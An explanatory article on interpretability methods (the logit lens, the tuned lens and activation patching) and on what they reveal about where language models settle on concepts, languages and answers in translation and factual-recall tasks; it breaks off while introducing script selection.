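# Where language models settle on a concept: late layers, patching and the logit lens

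## How a language model's layers produce a word, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software around it picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which the text passes through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has 12 layers in its smallest version and 48 in its largest.

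Researchers can record every number that a language model's layers compute. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the model's behaviour by working out what those numbers do. One open question is what the last few layers contribute. To complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", a model has to get from the landmark to the city, and from the city to the word. The last few layers may identify the city, or an earlier layer may identify it and the last ones only turn it into a word. Researchers get different answers with different methods, partly because of how the methods themselves work.

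### From tokens to a next word

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2).

Each layer then adds to these vectors in two steps. Its attention part lets each position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Each head computes how much weight a position should give to itself and to each earlier position, then takes a weighted sum of the information from those positions. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability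 by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward parts transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

The vector that the model keeps at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h'_l)$$

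Here $h_{l-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, and $h'_l$ is the stream after the layer's attention part adds its output. The state at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum makes the methods below possible, because a researcher can stop at any layer and find a vector of the same dimension and general kind.

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the vector (roughly, rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, its logit $z$. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

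$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits count. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 4, it is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable.

The model makes a prediction at every position, but the next word comes from the last one, so the question about the final layers is mainly about the residual stream at that position. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 24 of 48, for example, is at 50 percent. "The final layers" means roughly the last tenth, or the last five layers of 48 and the last three of 32.

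### Recognizing a concept and producing a word

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. They give the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the sentence around it. Once a reader or a model has identified the meaning as the financial institution, the concept is the same wherever it appears.

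Identifying a concept in the input is a separate task from resolving it into an output token. A model that has recognized the Colosseum may still have several possible words to produce. After "is in the city of" the right token is "Rome", and after "is in the country of" it is "Italy". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to one of the main experimental methods, use this prompt to show how much a short sentence involves. Comparing it with the same prompt about the Louvre isolates the landmark, comparing "city of" with "country of" isolates the attribute requested, and comparing it with "Il Colosseo è dentro" isolates the language. A researcher who reports that a model has "the concept" at layer 20 has to specify whether that means the landmark, the attribute or the language.

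The two tasks also tend to happen at different positions in the text. A model can identify the Colosseum at the position of its name, but the output comes from the last position, and only attention can carry information from one to the other. That information might represent the landmark, the city, or something close to the finished word.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to look inside is to skip the remaining layers. The logit lens takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer $l$ and applies the final normalization and the unembedding to it straight away:

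$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

The model's true output from the same point is $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} f_k)$, where $f_k$ is everything layer $k$ adds. The lens sets that sum to zero. The method dates from 2020, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). On GPT-2, the lens's predictions moved more or less steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

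Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, used the logit lens on short family stories. A story might mention a man's son and then the son's sister, and stop just before the word for her relation to the man, "daughter". They tested models from five families, with between 120 million and 14 billion parameters. In all of them, the lens gave very high probability to words for family relations from about two-thirds of the way up the layers. They chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close a state already is to one from which the answer can be read directly.

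The logit lens can miss an answer that a middle layer already contains, because the layer may not store it in a format that the unembedding can decode. This happens in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens was also systematically biased towards certain words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with a gap of 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model. Belrose and colleagues attribute much of this to representational drift, in which the same feature takes a different form at different depths. The statistics of the residual stream often change sharply at the last layer, so a lens built for that layer can give misleading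 results at all earlier ones.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer. The correction is affine, meaning that it multiplies the vector by a matrix $A_l$ and adds a constant vector $b_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final output, while the model itself stays frozen. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth, and with much less bias.

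Barez and colleagues warn that the tuned lens's learned correction can hide intermediate steps. The lens estimates which output a state will probably lead to, and it may base that estimate on a clue that the model has not yet turned into an answer. A recent alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned correction with the average effect of a state on later outputs. Barez and colleagues also point out that the logit lens and the tuned lens are both correlational, so a token that a lens shows may have no effect on later computation, and the lens may miss tokens that do.

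Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens and the model rely on the same directions in the residual stream. They found the directions the lens relied on, removed them from the model's own states, and saw that these directions tended to matter disproportionately for the model's output too. This makes the lens more credible, but it does not show that the word the lens displays for a given prompt is the one the model is using.

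### Activation patching

To find out what a state does, one has to change it. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and compares the outputs. It takes three runs. The source run processes one prompt, say "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its internal states. The target run processes a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". A third run repeats the target prompt, but at layer $l$ and position $i$ the researcher overwrites the state with the stored one,

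$$h^{\text{patched}}_{l,i} = h^{\text{source}}_{l,i}$$

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the transplanted state was sufficient to bring that about.

A common measure of the effect is the logit difference, $D = z_{\text{source answer}} - z_{\text{target answer}}$, scaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete transfer:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

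Suppose $D$ is −4 in the target run and 4 in the source run. A patch that raises $D$ in the target run to 2 has a score of 6/8, or 0.75.

Lincroft and colleagues describe a case in which the logit lens and patching gave different results. They took the state at the word "Tower" after layer 20 and read it with the logit lens, which ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they patched the same state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A researcher using only the lens might have concluded that the model had identified only the country by layer 20, but the later layers produced the city from that same state.

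Patches vary in how much they replace. A whole-state patch replaces the entire residual-stream vector at a position. A narrower patch replaces the output of one attention head, or only what one position passes to another. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) uses this last kind in a small calculating transformer. It replaces what the output positions receive through attention from one input digit, without changing the residual stream at that digit. Doing this in layer 1 alone was enough to shift the answers towards those of the source run.

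The choice of source run also matters. What Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising patches a state from a run that shows the behaviour of interest into one that does not, to test whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising patches in the opposite direction, to test whether the state is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together. Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing.

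Restoring the neuron is enough, even though the head is also necessary, because the neuron's stored value comes from a run in which the head was working. Any state from a late layer likewise carries the results of all earlier layers, so a successful late patch doesn't show that the late layer in particular is responsible.

Researchers also use ablation, which removes or neutralizes a component or layer, to test whether the model needs it. They may set its output to zero or to its average over many texts. But removal can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and other components may then make up for part of the loss.

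### How the corrupted prompt and the metric change the result

In denoising experiments, the target prompt is usually a damaged version of the source prompt, called the corrupted input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of producing it. One adds large random noise to the vectors of the key words. The other swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

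In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, corrupting factual prompts with random noise gave a clear peak of importance in the feed-forward parts around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when words were swapped instead. Across the settings Zhang and Nanda tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They do not call the noise results illusory, and in certain arithmetic tasks swapping words gave the sharper peak. But a claim about the depth at which a model recalls a fact can evidently depend on how the experimenter corrupted the prompt.

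They suspect that the noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information, and a second task gives some support for this. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads, called name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it. On intact sentences, they gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Other heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring those heads' output fully recovered the answer after a word swap (a logit-difference score of 1.04), but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49).

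The results also depend on which word is changed, because a patch traces only what differs between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda give another example, a pair of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries. Comparing these prompts finds the components that handle the person but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country, since both prompts depend on them equally.

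The choice of metric also matters. Probability cannot fall below zero, so it can hide components that work against an answer. In a two-word vocabulary, for example, a logit difference of −4 in the target run gives the source's answer a probability of 1.8 percent. A patch that lowers the difference to −6 has a substantial effect in logits, but it lowers the probability only to 0.2 percent, a change that is hard to distinguish from noise. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in GPT-2 small, where two heads are known to lower the score of the correct name. After the word swap, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and one of the two heads went undetected. Logit difference caught both. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words and measuring logit difference where the task allows it. Using logit difference is especially important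 for questions about late layers, because those layers may suppress answers.

Finally, researchers must choose how many layers to patch at once. Some studies restore a window of adjacent layers together. With windows of three, five and ten layers, Zhang and Nanda obtained peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may have a joint effect that none has alone, so researchers can attribute such a result only to the window as a whole, not to the layer at its centre.

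### Why a patch after the last layer must work

The unembedding computes the next word using only the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. If a researcher replaces that vector with the one from the source run, the output will exactly match that run's output. This would be true even of a network with random weights, so a whole-state patch that succeeds after the last layer is not evidence that the final layers determine the word.

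Curth and colleagues note that if two prompts differ in one token, patching that token's starting vector must also transfer the prediction perfectly, since it turns one prompt into the other. Patching all positions at once succeeds at every layer, because the later layers then have nothing from the target run to work on. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

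The earliest layer at which a patch at the last position works can be informative. Curth and colleagues explain that if the patch restores the source's prediction at some layer before the last, all the relevant information about the changed token has already reached the last position, and no later layer brings in conflicting information from elsewhere in the prompt. If the patch fails, later layers are still bringing in information that affects the prediction. The earliest successful layer therefore shows when the relevant information has arrived, but not how much the remaining layers process it.

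*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) encounters this ambiguity in one of its tasks, where a Llama model adds a number of days to a day of the week. Whole-state patches at the last position transfer the answer from about layer 18 onward, but they don't show whether the model computes the sum there or copies it from another position. Further patches indicate that the number reaches the last position at layer 15. The starting day seems to follow at layer 18, since patching it at its own position stops having an effect at about that depth. The starting day and the answer therefore appear at about the same layer. A whole-state patch at layer 18 would transfer the answer whether the vector held the finished sum or held the number and the starting day separately.

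Better-chosen prompts can separate such cases. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions with lettered answers. In its prompts, each possible intermediate result leads to a different letter, so patching in a pointer to the answer produces a different letter from patching in the answer itself. Patches at the colon in the prompt moved the pointer in up to 78.6 percent of cases between layers 23 and 29. From layer 30 on, they carried over the source's letter instead. Checking only whether the patch changed the answer would have shown success throughout and missed the change at layer 30.

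### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose a model has six layers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome". The residual stream at its last position holds two numbers, $(x, y)$, both initially zero. The logit for "Paris" is $y$ and the logit for "Rome" is $-y$, with no normalization. Layer 3 uses the context to set $x$ to 2 if the next word should be "Paris", or to −2 if it should be "Rome". Layer 6 copies $x$ into $y$. The other layers do nothing.

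On a Paris prompt, the final state is (2, 2). The logits are 2 and −2, and the probability of "Paris" is $e^2/(e^2 + e^{-2})$, or 98 percent. The table follows this prompt layer by layer. The patch column gives the output when the state after a given layer is replaced with the one from a Rome run.

| Layer | State after it | Logit lens, "Paris" | Output after a patch from a Rome run | Output without this layer |
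|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 50% | Paris, 98% | Paris, 98% |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 50% | Paris, 98% | Paris, 98% |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 50% | Rome, 98% | even, 50% each |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 50% | Rome, 98% | Paris, 98% |
| 5 | (2, 0) | 50% | Rome, 98% | Paris, 98% |
| 6 | (2, 2) | 98% | Rome, 98% | even, 50% each |

The logit lens shows nothing until layer 6, because it reads only $y$. The patch flips the answer from layer 3 on. It has no effect before that, because the two runs are still identical and layer 3 has yet to read the target's own context. Deleting either layer 3 or layer 6 destroys the answer. The three methods place the answer at different layers, but all of their measurements are correct. The lens measures when the answer becomes readable, the patch measures when the state becomes causally sufficient, and the deletions measure which layers the model cannot do without.

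A tuned lens would support the same conclusion as the patch. Its correction for layer 3 can move $x$ into the place of $y$, which gives "Paris" a probability of 98 percent three layers before the logit lens shows any sign of it.

These measurements don't show what $x$ represents. If all the Paris prompts mention the Eiffel Tower and all the Rome prompts mention the Colosseum, $x$ could represent either the city or the landmark, and every figure in the table would be the same. If it represents the landmark, layer 6 converts the landmark to the city. Prompts that mention other landmarks can help separate the two cases. If the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower give the same $x$, it probably represents the city. If they give different values that layer 6 maps to the same word, the model doesn't settle on the city until layer 6.

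### Five accounts of the final layers

Researchers have proposed several accounts of what happens in a model's late layers, and these lead to different expectations. Some are compatible, since a model may build up a prediction slowly and still correct it at the end.

According to the late-resolution account, the final layers determine the concept or answer. Before them, the last position should hold ingredients or competing candidates, and no fair reading of the state should show a settled winner. A patch that carries only the answer should therefore have nothing to transfer until the last tenth of the layers. A whole-state patch may well succeed earlier, as it does in the landmark version of the toy model, so early success with one does not refute this account.

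Under the late readout hypothesis, the model chooses the answer in earlier layers, and the final layers turn that choice into a token. Prompts that reach the same answer by different routes should then produce a common internal signal well before the end, and copying that signal alone into another run should transfer the answer. The logit lens may still show no clear answer until the last layers. Removing those layers should make the output unclear without shifting it towards a competing answer.

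If gradual refinement is right, no single layer is decisive. Many layers each shift the prediction a little, lens readings improve step by step, and removing any one layer does little harm. Belrose and colleagues hold this view, as do Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), who describe the process in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* as guessing and then refining. They report that in Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top choice after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75 percent of cases, compared with about a third for the model's final predictions. Around 80 percent of those early choices had changed by the end. The lens itself may contribute to this pattern, because a tuned lens with little information to go on does best by predicting frequent words. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the lens and maintain that it reflects what the early layers contain.

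Late correction means that the final layers adjust, suppress or recalibrate an answer that already exists. It should show up as a lens reading that gets worse towards the end. Curth and colleagues saw this in almost all their models, where the probability of family words dipped in the final layers and the predictions became more spread out. They suggest that this may improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens found the correct relation in up to 50 percent of the longest stories at intermediate layers, but only 10 percent remained at the output, where a blank line often replaced it. They attribute this partly to the model being trained to expect a different prompt format, so it is weak evidence for suppression in general. If the late-correction account holds, removing the final layers should preserve the answer but worsen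 calibration. Where those layers had suppressed a correct answer, removing them should restore it.

On the last account, distributed computation, several sets of layers can produce the same answer, so the answer has no single location. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide illustrates this with an OR gate, a circuit that works as long as either of two components does. Restoring either component repairs the behaviour, so each looks sufficient, but neither looks necessary because the circuit still works when only one is disabled. A search that removes one layer at a time will miss the model's dependence on these components, because the behaviour fails only when both are disabled together.

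## Translating a word: when the language and the concept are settled

Translation is a convenient test of what the final layers contribute, because the same concept has a different word in each language. The English "lemon" is "limone" in Italian and "柠檬" in Chinese. If the final layers only put an existing answer into words, researchers should be able to find the concept in earlier layers and change it there without changing the output language.

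### English words in the middle layers

Llama 2 is a family of models from Meta with 32, 40 or 80 layers. English makes up almost 90 percent of its training text, and Chinese 0.13 percent. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to test whether these models go through English when they process other languages. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then ended with a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), and an opening quotation mark. The correct next token was "花". The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so at each layer the lens gave one probability for the Chinese word and one for the English word.

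Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. It then declined as the Chinese word's probability rose, slowly at first and then steeply in the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern, and so did Mistral-7B, which is from outside the Llama family. The pattern also appeared when the output was French, German or Russian, and when the model had to fill in a missing word instead of translating. The exception was a task where the model only repeated a Chinese word, in which the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

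Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its learned correction could convert an internal "flower" into "花" and hide the intermediate English step they were looking for.

### A concept space, or translation through English

These results have two possible explanations. The model may find the English word first and then translate it. Or the middle layers may represent the concept in a form that is not English, but that the lens decodes as English because English words are the closest match.

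Wendler and colleagues favour the second explanation. They support it with a measure called token energy, which captures how much of a state lies in directions that affect the immediate prediction. It compares the state $h$ with the vectors $u_t$ that the unembedding holds for each token:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_t, u_{t'}) \text{ over all pairs of tokens}}$$

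In the 80-layer model, the lens gave no clear prediction in layers 1 to 40. English was the most likely language in layers 41 to 70, but the energy stayed at around 20 percent. It rose to about 30 percent only in layers 71 to 80, where Chinese became the most likely. Most of the state in the middle layers therefore lies in directions that do not affect the lens's predictions. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model uses these directions for context and for information about the target language, and they call this stage a concept space. They suggest that in the last layers the model moves into a token space, where it discards information it doesn't need to predict the next word.

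A state that encodes no language could still look English through the logit lens. In a made-up example, each vector has two coordinates, the first for the concept and the second for the language. Suppose the English word's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the Chinese word's is (0.6, −0.8). The English vector has the larger concept coordinate, as Wendler and colleagues would expect after so much English training text. A state of (5, 0) encodes only the concept. It gives English a logit of 4 and Chinese a logit of 3, so the lens rates the English word $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable. If a late layer then adds −3 to the language coordinate, the logits become 2.2 and 5.4, and the Chinese word is about 25 times as probable. The lens would show a switch from English to Chinese, although the model never represented an English word.

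The energy measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. They show that the middle layers contain much more than an English word, though the English word could still be part of the mix.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models go through English when writing in other languages. They studied four larger models as they wrote whole sentences. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" did not pass through English. In Mandarin text, the English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers for 41 percent of words in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages, and for 71 percent in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four.

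As well as the logit lens, Schut and colleagues used steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to push the output towards a topic. They steered non-English text with vectors derived either from English sentences or from sentences in the output language. The English vectors generally worked better, which they take as evidence that the models select these words in English. Another possible reason is that models trained on far more English form cleaner vectors for English words.

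Some of their other results suggest a shared space. Steering vectors for the same concept in different languages were fairly similar. The researchers could also blend the states for the same fact in two languages without much change in accuracy, although the models tended to answer in English. The two groups therefore agree that languages share much of the middle layers, and disagree mainly about how closely that shared part resembles English.

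### Patching one translation into another

The logit lens can't show whether the later layers use the concept it displays, so in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) moved states between two translation prompts. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers are numbered here from 0 to 31.

In their example, the task in the source prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, so the correct answer is "libro". The task in the target prompt is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese, which gives "柠檬". Each prompt begins with five solved examples and ends with an opening quotation mark. The researchers patched the whole state at that last token, one layer at a time.

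The two prompts differ in concept and output language, so there are four possible answers: either concept in either language. For each answer, Dumas and colleagues added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all suitable words, including synonyms from a multilingual dictionary. They averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts, which combined 41 source concepts with 38 target concepts.

| Layer patched | Most probable answer | Output language comes from | Concept comes from |
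|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, Chinese) | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, Italian) | source prompt | target prompt |
| 16 or 17–31 | "libro" (book, Italian) | source prompt | source prompt |

Up to layer 11, the patch makes no difference to the answer. The last token's state does not yet contain anything specific to the translation, so the later layers can still get both the language and the concept from the target prompt. Dumas and colleagues confirmed this with source prompts that had the same format but used random words in random languages, and so defined no task. Patches from these prompts did no harm up to layer 11 either. They suggest that at that depth the state at the quotation mark mainly indicates that an answer belongs there.

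From layer 12, the patched state carries the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers therefore take the concept of a lemon from the French word in the target prompt and produce "limone", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. This shows that the output language reaches the last token before the concept does.

From layer 16 or 17, the output is "libro". The French word for lemon is still in the target prompt, but no later layer brings it into the answer, so the concept must have reached the last token by about half depth. Dumas and colleagues estimate that it arrives gradually over layers 16 to 20, which leaves at least eleven layers after that.

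Dumas and colleagues also patched the source state into a prompt that contains no translation and only has the model repeat a token. The model produced the source concept in the source prompt's language, again from layer 16 onward. The state at half depth therefore holds enough for the later layers to produce the right word without the rest of the translation prompt.

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to the same 32-layer model with very similar prompts, and the probability of the target-language word rose steeply only in the last five layers. The model's internal state is thus sufficient to cause the answer roughly ten layers before the lens can read the answer from it. The late-readout account predicts this gap. In an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) point out that patching avoids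 pitfalls of the lens because the model's own later layers process the state.

The experiment doesn't show what the state contains at layer 17. A whole-state patch moves the language and the concept together, so the result would be the same whether the state already represented the Italian word "libro" in a form that the lens can't decode or held "book" and "Italian" separately. The later layers would only have to convert the chosen word into the output format in the first case, but would still have to combine the concept and the language into a word in the second.

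### Testing whether concept and language are separate

Dumas and colleagues considered two hypotheses. The first is that the model represents concept and language independently. It would work out the output language, identify the concept, and then express the concept in that language. The second is that a concept is always entangled with a language. The model would then represent something like "book, in German" and need a procedure for turning German words into Italian ones. With ten languages, the model would need ten procedures under the first hypothesis, one for each output language, and 90 under the second, one for each ordered pair.

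Patching at the last token could not produce the Chinese word for "book", because by the time the concept of a book reaches that position, the state there already specifies Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore patched at an earlier position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the state there with the one from the German word for "book", at a chosen layer and all later ones. They did not patch the last token of the target prompt, so it still received the instruction to answer in Chinese.

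The model now output the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, as long as the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. If it began later, the model still output "lemon", because the last token's representation already contained the concept. This supports the half-depth estimate using a different position in the prompt. It also shows that a patch can change the concept without changing the language. But both hypotheses predict this result, because a model with a procedure for translating German to Chinese would also output the right word.

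To separate the hypotheses, they averaged the concept over several languages. They ran five source prompts for the same concept, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and with five different output languages. They then patched in the average of the five states. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

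If concept and language are represented separately, averaging the representations of the five words preserves the concept and mixes only the language parts. If they are entangled, there is no common part to preserve, so the average should be a mix of five different words, and the model should translate it less well.

Patching in an average across several languages gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than patching from a single prompt. Averaging over five different sets of examples for the same language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. A word in one language may not lead the model to quite the right concept, and the other languages can compensate.

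They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The order of events was less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, where the stage at which the patch gives the target's concept in the source's language was weaker. This suggests that language and concept are settled closer together in these models than in Llama 2 7B.

Dumas and colleagues also patched the averaged states into prompts that ask for a definition. Llama 2 7B's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as when it saw the word itself, and sometimes closer. The model can use the averaged state to define the concept, so the state holds more than a link to the word's translations.

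### How much the averaging test proves

One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the correct answer. The average therefore included a state that the model computed from the Chinese word, and this may have contributed to the higher probability.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the test without this overlap. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the source prompts, which still left up to 42 language pairs to average over. They also used more varied material, 398 nouns from human translations, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, since two words such as "organ" and "organizer" can share a first token. They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, at 26 points during its training. For most language pairs, patching in the averaged concept gave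 translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones, even early in training.

This makes it unlikely that Dumas and colleagues' result depended on the Chinese prompt. But when Körner and colleagues read the translations, they found that some of the apparent gains did not reflect better translation. In French, "coin" means "corner", and without a patch EuroLLM tended to copy the word into English. "Femme" can mean "woman" or "wife", and the model chose "woman" where the dataset expected "wife". An average over other languages can raise the score just by steering the model away from copying a word or towards the expected sense. This weakens the case that the higher scores reflect a clearer concept, but the argument for a shared representation depends only on averaging not making translation worse.

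The test also does not distinguish a neutral concept space from an English one. If the states for "Buch", "libro" and "книга" all lie close to an internal English "book", their average will too, and the model will translate the word well. Averaging would fail only if each language had its own, unrelated representation. The results rule that out for the words in these experiments, but are compatible with the English bias that Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues describe.

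Dumas and colleagues also used simple words, for concepts that one can draw, such as a book or a lemon, and prompts for one word at a time. They did not test concepts that belong to a single language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. They note that concept and language may also be entangled in subtler ways that their patches wouldn't reveal. In Schut and colleagues' sentences, grammatical words did not follow the same path as nouns and verbs, which is one reason for caution.

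### The opposite order in factual questions

A translation prompt supplies the concept in another language, whereas a factual question requires the model to retrieve the answer from what it learned in training. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, applied last-token patches to factual questions in XGLM and in a 9-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM. They divided each fact into a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object (Paris), and varied these parts and the language in three experiments. The source prompt was always in English.

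In the first experiment, both prompts were in English. The source might be "The capital of France is" and the target "The language spoken in Germany is". Patches in the middle layers could produce "Berlin", which combines the source's relation with the target's subject. Patches in later layers produced "Paris". The relation therefore reaches the last token before the object does.

The second experiment kept the relation the same and changed the subject and the language. The researchers patched a state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). If the output is the English "Berlin", the patched state specifies the language but not yet the object. If it is the Spanish "París", the state contains the object before the language. The first answer was far more common. In EuroLLM it occurred in 34 percent of the Spanish examples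 and 76 percent of the Korean ones, while the second occurred in 5 percent and 0.1 percent.

The third experiment kept the subject and changed the relation and the language, for example by patching "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". EuroLLM took the relation from the English prompt and the language from the other prompt, giving answers like "París", in 42 percent of the Spanish examples and 71 percent of the Korean ones. The reverse combination occurred in 3 and 5 percent. The exception was Vietnamese, which EuroLLM's training data did not cover and for which both rates were low. So in general, the relation arrives first, then the language, and finally the object.

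Both groups describe this as the opposite of the order in translation, where the language came first and the concept second. Whether the orders differ depends on which steps one compares. Dumas and colleagues used the same task, translation, in both prompts, so their patches could not show when the model identifies the task, the nearest equivalent of Fierro and colleagues' relation. In both studies, the output language reaches the last token before the thing the model has to name, whether the book or the city. On this reading the two results are compatible, and the factual experiments add an earlier step that the translation experiments could not detect.

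The findings differ on the later layers. In the translation prompts, the model's activations were enough to produce the answer long before the logit lens could decode it. Fierro and colleagues applied a method like the logit lens to the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward parts, and recorded the layers at which these outputs decode to the correct object. For English, those layers coincided with the ones where a patch begins to transfer the object. They conclude that the object becomes available and readable at the same point, and that the model does not hold it in a hidden form for the final layers to decode. Their models were trained on a more balanced mix of languages than Llama 2, and decoding a single part's output is not the same as decoding the whole residual stream. But the result shows that the long gap in Llama 2's translations need not occur in other tasks.

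The order may also depend on the type of model. Fierro and colleagues tested mT5, which has one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same depth, between layers 15 and 21 of the 24 output layers. They suggest this is because every output layer has access to the finished representation of the input, so the model doesn't need to collect the parts at different times, but they don't consider the question settled.

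### Choosing a script in the last ten layers

Even after the concept and the language are fixed, the model may still have to select a script. Hindi speakers, for example, write in both Devanagari and Latin letters. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studies how models select between the scripts of a language.

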